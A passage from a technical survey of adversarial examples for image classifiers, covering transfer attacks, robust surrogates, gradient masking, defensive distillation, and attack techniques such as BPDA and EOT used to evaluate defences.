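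MI-FGSM raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% and on HGD from 5.9% to 17.9%. But as the one-pixel example shows, momentum also pushes more pixels to the edge of the box, which makes the perturbation larger in the ℓ2 norm. FGSM does the same in a single step. Transfer depends heavily on perturbation size, so some of the improvement may come from a larger perturbation rather than a better direction.

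Other remedies change the gradient that enters this update. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) adds the difference between the average gradient at random nearby points and the gradient at the current image. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, the current gradient cancels out and only the neighbourhood's average remains. Input transformations average over altered copies instead:

ḡ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(Tᵢ(x + δ), y)

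where each Tᵢ might resize the image, shift it, shuffle its blocks or mix in a little of another photograph. The simplest version, DIM, uses one random resizing with padding at each step. A direction that raises the loss only when an object sits at exactly one position and scale tends to average out, and a network with a different architecture is unlikely to share it.

A third group of methods looks for flat maxima. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), for example, solves

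maximise over δ: [ min over n of L(x + δ + n, y) ], with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

so the loss has to stay high even at the least favourable point nearby. To see why this could help, suppose that the surrogate's loss has a peak of height 5 that is 0.1 wide and another of height 4 that is 1 wide. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies 0.2 to one side, the top of the narrow peak falls on low ground in the target, while the top of the broad one is still high.

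Ensembles average over networks. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of K networks, which amounts to

maximise over δ: −ln[ (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(y | x + δ) ]

and later attacks averaged the logits or the losses. These choices are not equivalent. If a network is already fooled and gives the true class a probability of 0.001, lowering that to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to its own loss but hardly changes the average probability. An attack on the average probability therefore concentrates on the networks that still answer correctly, whereas an attack on the average loss can spend effort on those it has already fooled.

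Wang and colleagues measured these success rates, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate except in the ensemble row:

| Method | ViT | HGD | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| DIM (random resizing) | 27.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
| VMI-FGSM (neighbourhood gradient) | 31.9% | 47.5% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
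| RAP (flat maxima) | 23.8% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 42.9% |
| MEF (flat maxima) | 68.4% | 86.7% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| Ensemble of four convolutional networks | 32.2% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 43.4% |
| DRA (fine-tuned surrogate) | 75.3% | 93.2% | 75.3% | 70.8% |

MEF, which also samples the neighbourhood of each image, raised the success rate against HGD from 5.9% to 86.7% without any information about the denoiser. Much of the original failure was therefore due to overfitting.

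Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, and they blame comparisons with weak baselines. They also note that many of the gains come from computing extra gradients, and that papers should report this added computation. Some studies also test perturbed images as floating-point numbers, but a real attacker would have to save them as PNG or JPG files, which rounds or compresses the changes.

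### Filtering

A purifier p processes the attacker's image before it reaches the classifier f, so the target computes f(p(x + δ)). An attack computed on a surrogate without a purifier does not account for p. Suppose the purifier replaced each pixel with the average of itself and the next pixel in its row. A perturbation that alternated between +16 and −16 along the row would vanish, but one that raised a whole block by 16 would pass through almost unchanged, except at the block's edges. Real purifiers are far more complicated, but they too can remove some patterns and leave others.

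Comparing MI-FGSM and TIM in the benchmark makes it possible to separate filtering from overfitting. TIM is MI-FGSM with the gradient blurred by a Gaussian kernel before each step, which makes the perturbation smoother. Each attack fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, and their success rates on ViT were within a percentage point of each other. On DiffPure, however, TIM reached 32.3% and MI-FGSM 13.3%. TIM also did better on HGD (25.4% against 17.9%) and randomised smoothing (32.5% against 27.4%), but worse on Swin, another undefended transformer (19.0% against 28.1%).

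PI-FGSM shows the same pattern. When a pixel's accumulated change would exceed the budget, the attack passes the excess on to the surrounding pixels, so the perturbation forms patches. It fooled DiffPure on 38.3% of the images, compared with 22.9% for VMI-FGSM, but it fooled ViT on only 16.3%, compared with 31.9% for VMI-FGSM. The better choice of attack therefore depends on whether the attacker expects a filter or an unfamiliar architecture.

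The rates for a purified model also depend on the classifier behind the filter, which may differ from ResNet-50, so the 5.9% on HGD does not measure what the denoiser contributes.

### Randomness

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. This protects against adversarial examples that lie in small pockets of wrong answers. If a pocket is 0.2 wide in one direction, with the example at its centre, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in that direction, only 31% of the noisy copies stay inside the pocket, so the vote restores the correct class. If the example instead lies beyond a flat boundary with wrong answers everywhere on the far side, more than half of the copies stay on that side and the vote is still wrong.

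Flat maxima should therefore help against randomness as well as overfitting. MI-FGSM scored 27.4% on the smoothed model, hardly above the 26% of the weakest attacks, while MEF reached 41.2%. Smoothed classifiers are also hard to attack because the network inside them has usually been trained on noisy images, so it tends to rely less on fine detail. DRA, which changed what the surrogate responds to, scored highest on the smoothed model, at 85.7%.

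### Different features

Transferred examples succeed less often against adversarially trained models for two reasons. Under the alignment formula of Demontis and colleagues, a small transferred perturbation of L2 size ε raises the target's loss by about ε‖g‖₂ cos θ, where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. Adversarial training tends to shrink ‖g‖₂ because it penalises a loss that rises quickly near the training images. It also discourages reliance on the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. If the surrogate relies on those patterns and the target does not, cos θ is also small.

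Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested the role of features by changing the surrogate and keeping the attack fixed. They used ResNet-50 networks that others had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of different sizes. From each one they made 1,000 targeted ImageNet examples within 16/255, using 300 steps that combined momentum, random transformations and gradient blurring. These are the shares that received the attacker's chosen label:

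| ℓ2 budget in the surrogate's training | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match images with captions, so it differs from the surrogate in both design and training. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 224 by 224 colour pixels, would change each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Training against changes that small still nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and increased it more than eightfold on ViT.

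For convolutional targets, success peaked near 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network still uses many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, but relies mainly on the ones those networks share. With more robustness, it stops using fragile features altogether, so attacks generated on it don't alter the features that undefended targets depend on.

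They also tried to make a target network's penultimate layer respond as it would to a different image. Examples from slightly robust surrogates did this on every network tested, while those from ordinary surrogates largely failed. This suggests that examples transfer because the networks' features overlap broadly, rather than because a few weak points happen to coincide. However, ResNet-50 was the only surrogate architecture used, so the best level of robustness may differ for other architectures.

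Examples from an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to targets adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, but more robust surrogates produced examples that transferred more often. The perturbations were larger than those the targets had trained on, so the targets were not necessarily robust to them. A mismatch between the surrogate's features and the targets' features better explains much of this failure.

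The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients better match how real images of each class are distributed. It reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, ten points more than OPS, although OPS did better on HGD, DiffPure and all the undefended targets. Attacks that kept the ordinary ResNet-50 and only improved the search gained little on the adversarially trained model.

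Robust surrogates help less when the perturbation budget is smaller. Djilani and colleagues found that, at 4/255, using them raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. Against the most robust models, they raised the success rate of BASES, which uses the target's responses to adjust the weights of several surrogates, from 1.26% to 12.55%. The attack still failed on about seven images in eight. Many images may have no adversarial example on these targets at this budget, in which case no choice of surrogate can help.

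### Training on transferred examples

Tramèr and colleagues turned transfer into a defence in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Train several reference networks with different settings from the network to be defended.
2. For each training image, make an FGSM example on every reference network.
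3. Train the new network on these examples together with the original images.

A network that trains on its own FGSM examples can learn a loss surface whose gradient is misleading, as happens in label leaking and catastrophic overfitting. If the examples come from fixed reference networks instead, the network cannot change the gradients used to make them, so they stay harmful until it learns to classify them correctly or to recognise one-step perturbations in general. Training on these examples also takes less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, though *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports slightly lower accuracy and slower convergence.

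Transfer rates cast doubt on the 2019 review on images, graphs and text, which argues that transferred FGSM examples are a good approximation to the worst perturbation, so training on them should nearly minimise the worst-case loss. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on about half of the images and a vision transformer on 12%, even at 16/255. An example that doesn't fool the network being trained cannot be close to that network's worst case. The review has better support for its claim that this training helps against attackers who use similar one-step examples.

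Later results support this. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before the gradient step, still gets around the defence. The random step moves the attacker away from the training image, where the gradient may be least informative. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a single network on its own adversarial examples, generated with a similar random step, but Wong and colleagues report that such training does not make a network robust to full-strength PGD.

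### Defending only against public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend only against transferred examples. They consider the white-box attacker unrealistic because strong attacks take expertise and access that few people have, so they assume an attacker who has only publicly available surrogate models. They based the defence on a game between this attacker and the defender, and tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

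Under the strongest transfer attack on ImageNet, *PubDef* kept 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. It lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarially trained ImageNet models can misclassify around 40% of them. This makes *PubDef* attractive to a company that can keep its weights secret.

The comparison favours *PubDef*, though, because adversarial training is designed to resist every perturbation within its budget, which lowers clean accuracy. *PubDef*'s narrower threat model also excludes attackers who query the target. Papernot and colleagues needed only a few thousand queries to train a useful surrogate for a digit classifier. An attacker could also modify a public network before using it, and DRA shows how much this can improve transfer.

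Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, fit a surrogate to the neighbourhood of a single image. The attacker trains the surrogate on the target's outputs for the image and its 299 closest matches in a random sample of 10,000, then attacks the surrogate with MI-FGSM. If the resulting image does not fool the target, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's output, shrinks the search region and tries again.

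They prove that, under assumptions they call mild, the attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. Ordinary transfer attacks have no such guarantee. The assumptions must fail when the target has no adversarial example in the search region, because no method could then find one. Still, the attack relies on the feedback that *PubDef*'s threat model rules out. Whether that threat model is reasonable depends on what the deployed system reveals and how many queries it allows.

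### Transfer tests and white-box robustness

A white-box attacker could have chosen any transferred example that stays within the perturbation budget. A model's accuracy on transferred examples therefore cannot be lower than its robust accuracy on the same images at the same budget, but it can be much higher.

With full access to the two ImageNet networks of Wong and colleagues, PGD lowered the accuracy of one from 60.90% to 43.43% at a budget of 2/255, and of the other from 55.45% to 30.18% at 4/255. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues used one of these networks, and I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 probably added very few errors to it despite a budget of 16/255. A defender who ran only that transfer test would have concluded that the model was almost immune to perturbations several times larger than those that sharply lower its accuracy under PGD.

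Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, because defences optimised against AutoAttack also withstood their black-box attacks. This is unsurprising given the inequality, provided the white-box evaluation is sound. But the inequality doesn't support inferring that a model is robust to white-box attacks because it withstands transferred examples.

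Testing against a fixed set of transferred examples can be inadequate even for a defender concerned only with black-box attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences on each of two datasets against black-box attackers who adapted to the defence. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25%.

Choosing surrogates is also difficult, because nobody can test all the models an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend testing with more than two surrogates, including at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment and suggest cut-offs of about 0.55 for similar models and 0.35 for dissimilar ones, since most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They did not test whether this scheme finds more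 adversarial examples than choosing surrogates at random. The results of Springer and of Djilani suggest that the surrogates should also differ in how they were trained and include some robust networks.

Transfer tests remain useful alongside white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so if transferred examples cause more errors than a direct attack at the same budget, the direct attack must be flawed. Djilani and colleagues recall an early case from the black-box work of Papernot and colleagues, in which adversarial training with small perturbations had hidden a network's useful gradients without removing its adversarial examples. Examples with twice the perturbation, made on a surrogate, still fooled the network.

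## Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when following a network's gradients does not lead to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist within the perturbation budget. The gradients may be zero or too noisy to follow. They may also appear normal but point in the wrong direction, so *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as the local gradient not usefully aligning with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

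Suppose that two networks each keep 60% accuracy under a PGD attack. In the first, the images still classified correctly have no adversarial example within the budget, so its robust accuracy is 60%. In the second, every image has an adversarial example within the budget but PGD misses most of them, so its robust accuracy is zero. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that telling the two cases apart is nontrivial.

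Networks can learn to mask their gradients during training, as in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, whether or not the designer intended it.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted from a method for compressing networks. It uses a softmax with a temperature T,

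pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the zᵢ are the logits. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

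A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one", which carries more information than "seven". Papernot and colleagues expected training on such labels to produce a smoother network, less affected by small changes to the input.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 values per image, to push the network towards a chosen wrong class. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 out of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 at a distillation temperature of 100.

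Papernot and colleagues took these tiny gradients as evidence of smoothness. They also argued that existing attacks were close to optimal against any model, and that it was therefore unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

The size of the logits explains the gradients more simply. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Step 4 removes the division but keeps the large logits, so a lead of 5 for the true class becomes a lead of 500. In the 32-bit arithmetic that Papernot and colleagues used, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to exactly zero for any lead above about 104, as in the earlier two-class example.

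### How the defence broke

Carlini and Wagner's measurements in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) fit this account. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. Their main fix to the attack was to divide the logits by T again when computing gradients. This does not change which logit is highest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. They also made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels.

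Against a distilled network, the repaired attack reached its chosen class on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but distillation offered no protection against it.

In the longer paper that introduced their ℓ2 attack, Carlini and Wagner used a loss built from logits, which avoids the softmax altogether. These are the success rates for chosen wrong labels at T = 100:

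| Attack on the distilled network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, as reported in 2015 | 0.45% | 5.11% |
| Original attack with the repairs | 96.4% | Not tested |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack | 100% | 100% |

The ℓ2 attack has no distance limit and should always succeed, so the distances are more informative than the last row. For random target classes, distillation raised the average distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that it added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the easiest wrong class was only 0.36 away on average, within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

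In the 2015 experiments with defensive distillation on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.45%. Under the later ℓ2 attack, temperature was uncorrelated with the distance between the original inputs and their adversarial examples (ρ = −0.05), so raising it had hindered the earlier attack without moving adversarial examples farther away.

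Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the defended network's gradients. They made examples that an undefended network misclassified with a large margin κ and tested them on the distilled network. All of them transferred at κ = 40, whereas transfer between two undefended networks needed a κ of only about 20.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also resists FGSM. Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM effective again, but it did not. Carlini and Wagner could not say why, and the result remains unexplained. Rounding to zero therefore does not fully explain the defence's resistance to attacks, though FGSM is a weak attack and its failure is poor evidence of robustness.

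*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defensive distillation method. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the revised version, by co-authors of the original, adds a measure of uncertainty and an extra class for suspicious inputs.

The same numerical failure can occur without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary networks trained on voting data often became so confident that their two output probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, which made the attack's gradients zero. A modified loss based on differences between logits solved the problem.

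### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types and give a technique for attacking defences that rely on each. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because part of the defence has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding is the standard example.

For example, a defence g might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification, which makes g a staircase function of the input. Its derivative is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation returns a zero gradient and PGD stays at its starting point.

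Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Since g(x) stays close to x, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which has derivative 1:

∇ₓ L(g(x), y) ≈ the gradient of L with respect to the classifier's input, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose that the loss depends on one rounded pixel q as L = q², that the pixel starts at 0.475, and that the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. With steps of 0.01, the attack proceeds as follows:

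| Step | Pixel | Rounded value | True derivative | BPDA derivative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.475 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

The first two steps do not change the classifier's input. The third crosses the threshold at 0.5, and the input jumps by 0.2, more than six times the budget. A pixel that started at 0.4 could not reach any threshold within the budget.

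The two effects balance if pixel values are spread evenly between thresholds. About 16% of pixels (0.031/0.2) then lie close enough to a threshold to jump in the direction the attacker wants. Each jumps by 0.2, so the average change after rounding is 0.031, the same as without the defence. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs and weights of ±0.01, the sign perturbation would still raise the score by about 0.96. BPDA works here because the identity matches the average effect of rounding, even though it is wrong for nearly every individual pixel.

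BPDA uses the smooth function only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass too would mean attacking a different network. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

This method fails when the substitute misrepresents how the defence responds. If g also turned the image into its negative, the identity would give every derivative the wrong sign, and the attacker would need a derivative of −1 instead. A nearest-neighbour detector's score has a derivative for the current set of neighbours, but moving the image changes which neighbours are nearest, so the gradient doesn't give the attacker a useful direction.

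A failed BPDA attack may also mean that the defence works. If g rounded MNIST pixels to pure black or white, with a threshold at 0.5, a black pixel that rose by 0.3 would still come out black. The rounding would therefore give black pixels real protection against any attack with a budget of 0.3.

One way to test whether a gradient helps an attack is to replace it with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for Hyperprior, a neural compression model used as a purifier. The attack worked about as well with noise as with Hyperprior's gradient, which suggests that the gradient was of little use and that the apparent robustness came from masking.

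Masking can also distort robustness estimates that don't rely on attacks. CLEVER is a score intended as a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses a staircase function to show that the score is not a lower bound.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed under one set of choices may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, t_k:

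∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

This is the same average that transfer attacks take over resized and shifted images, except that the defender's transformations replace the attacker's own.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 85%, and averaging 25 raises it to 95%. An attack with many steps averages out some noise even without EOT, but some of its steps undo earlier ones.

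One ImageNet defence from 2018 resizes each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at random in a frame of 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, reported 32.8% accuracy, and called a stronger attack over more patterns computationally impossible. But an attacker can sample a few new patterns at each step instead of computing a gradient for every one. Athalye and colleagues did this with expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

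EOT can fail for lack of samples, and it also fails when the randomised defence contains jumps. Suppose a defence adds uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to a pixel, then rounds the result to a multiple of 0.2. The average rounded value equals the original pixel, so it has a slope of 1, but every individual draw has a derivative of zero, and so does the average of those derivatives. Averaging alone therefore cannot get around the zero gradients of heavily quantised networks, although *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists EOT as a way to do so. The attacker also needs BPDA or another route the paper lists, such as a full-precision surrogate. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA and EOT against defences that were both random and non-differentiable.

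### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A third group of defences runs a long loop before classification. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an image x, it searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. This is meant to remove the perturbation, because G should produce only natural digits.

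Backpropagation through a defence that contains a long loop multiplies many derivatives together. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. If each contributes 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. In practice the derivatives are matrices, so the gradient vanishes in some directions and explodes in others, and the result may poorly reflect how the loss changes with the input.

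Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attack solves

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · (attack loss at G(z))

The gradient passes through the generator G once. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image this way, at a mean distance 1.46 times that for an undefended network. So the generator can produce digits that the classifier gets wrong, which undermines the idea behind the defence.

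But these examples did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented. Reparameterisation works only if the defence leaves h(z) unchanged, and Defense-GAN's imperfect search for z altered the attacker's images. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, and they also used it against PixelDefend, the other defence of this type. In their study, reparameterisation therefore broke only an idealised version of one defence, which makes it the least proven of the three techniques. Defences based on diffusion models, which also run long loops, later raised the same problem.

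### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks using the three techniques defeated six of these completely and one partially.

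| Defence | How it works | Claimed accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image from clean patches, among other methods | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images whose distances to neighbours are unusual | None stated | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Tested with one step only | 0% |
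| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples from an earlier network | 16% | 15% |

Each row uses the dataset and threat model of the original paper, so the results are not directly comparable across rows. Defense-GAN's figures are for MNIST, by far the easiest dataset, and its claim is for its strongest version.

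The count of seven includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which was not presented as a defence. "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples and said it was not a defence, but also argued that a detector based on it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues did not need to design an attack on the detector. They generated examples that the classifier alone misclassified with high confidence, and the detector accepted 97% of them as normal.

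Obfuscation can undo real robustness, as it did with thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 when it uses ten levels. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against an attack they had built for such inputs. BPDA, which replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp, reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against the weaker attack and learned to withstand only that one.

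Adversarial training survived partly because the finished network consists of ordinary layers, with no rounding, randomness or loop in front of them for these techniques to work around. Its training examples also came from PGD on the network's own gradients, a much stronger search than the one used for thermometer encoding. A network that stopped only a weak attack would therefore still have had a high training loss.

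The accuracy claimed in the original paper was also only 47%. The attacks had therefore succeeded on more than half of the images, which could hardly happen if the gradients were useless. The paper reported all the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. They add that adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet. The cascade method's claim held up because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported the result, though the accuracy was low.

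### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking. Each is something that a working attack should not produce.

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** Many small steps can follow changes in the gradient that a single step ignores. If they do worse, they have probably become stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker could use the same examples. The thermometer paper contained this sign: examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
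3. **An unlimited attack does not always succeed.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. The classifier then gives them all one answer, so on ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. An attack with no distance limit fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN on under 5% of images, which should have alarmed its designers.
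4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Random noise is a far weaker attack than following a useful gradient, so if 100,000 random points include an adversarial example and PGD finds none, the gradient is not helping.
5. **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best attack cannot get worse. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a strong version of PGD behaved erratically on one network as ε grew.

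Bender and colleagues add that the second sign can vary in degree. High accuracy against white-box attacks with fair accuracy against black-box attacks suggests a mixture of masking and real improvement.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for ImageNet classifiers, checks for gradient masking by comparing the loss gradient computed by backpropagation with an estimate made by changing the image slightly and recomputing the loss. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were of ordinary size, so the paper concludes that its defence does not mask gradients.

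That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the movements were so small. The largest had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, which changes a typical value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.00003. A budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by about 600 times as much. The check can catch a gradient that is wrong at the image itself, but it provides little evidence about whether following the gradient would produce an adversarial example.

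### When a defence passes all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a checklist, claiming that a defence with none of the signs did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample to this claim in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

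Popovic and colleagues chose Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside the network, usually to its weights, and learns during training how much to add. The original PNI paper had reported none of the five signs of gradient masking. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ImageNet networks with and without PNI, then attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The table gives accuracy for the version of PNI with one noise level per layer. DeiT-S is a vision transformer.

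| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under plain PGD, PNI's noise seemed to add up to ten points of accuracy. With EOT, the gain disappeared and the noisy networks did worse than those without noise. This reversal occurred in all 16 PNI networks tested. Gradient masking explains the improvement credited to PNI, but most of the networks' robustness survived EOT because it came from adversarial training.

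The comparison has two weaknesses. EOT used 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, but the attack on the networks without noise used only one. With equal computation, the accuracy of those networks might have fallen a little too, which could narrow the smaller gaps. Popovic and colleagues also rely on the original PNI paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist, and do not publish the full checklist for their own networks. Masking is still the only good explanation for the 16-point drop for ResNet-50 at 4/255.

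PNI does not show the usual signs of gradient masking because those signs appear when gradients stop working, and noise only weakens them. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so ten-step attacks still succeed more often than one-step attacks, white-box attacks still succeed more often than black-box ones, and larger perturbation budgets still cause more errors. Every attack nevertheless finds fewer adversarial examples than it should. The absence of these signs therefore does not show that an attack is succeeding, although the presence of one is good evidence that it is failing.

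*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses three properties from the 2018 guidelines to argue that its defence does not obfuscate gradients, though it also reports results under AutoAttack. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector's gradients are not obfuscated, partly because white-box attacks worked and transferred examples did not. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

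Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that this will not catch every case either. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a form of masking that EOT would probably miss. It links masking in several defences to label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels and need not produce shattered, random or vanishing gradients. If such a network has no randomness, every draw gives the same gradient, so EOT's averaging changes nothing. The paper's attack is instead guided by a surrogate that does not mask its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients, because the attack that would reveal it may not exist yet.

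## Adaptive attacks and why one method does not break every defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack for one particular defence, based on how that defence works. BPDA and EOT are techniques for building such attacks, and each suits only some defences. An attack that broke earlier defences may therefore fail on a new one, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the new defence is robust.

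### What follows from a failed attack

The argument "a strong attack failed, so the defence is robust" leaves out four premises:

1. The attack's objective matches the way the defence can fail, so a higher value means a more successful attack.
2. The search came close to the best value of that objective.
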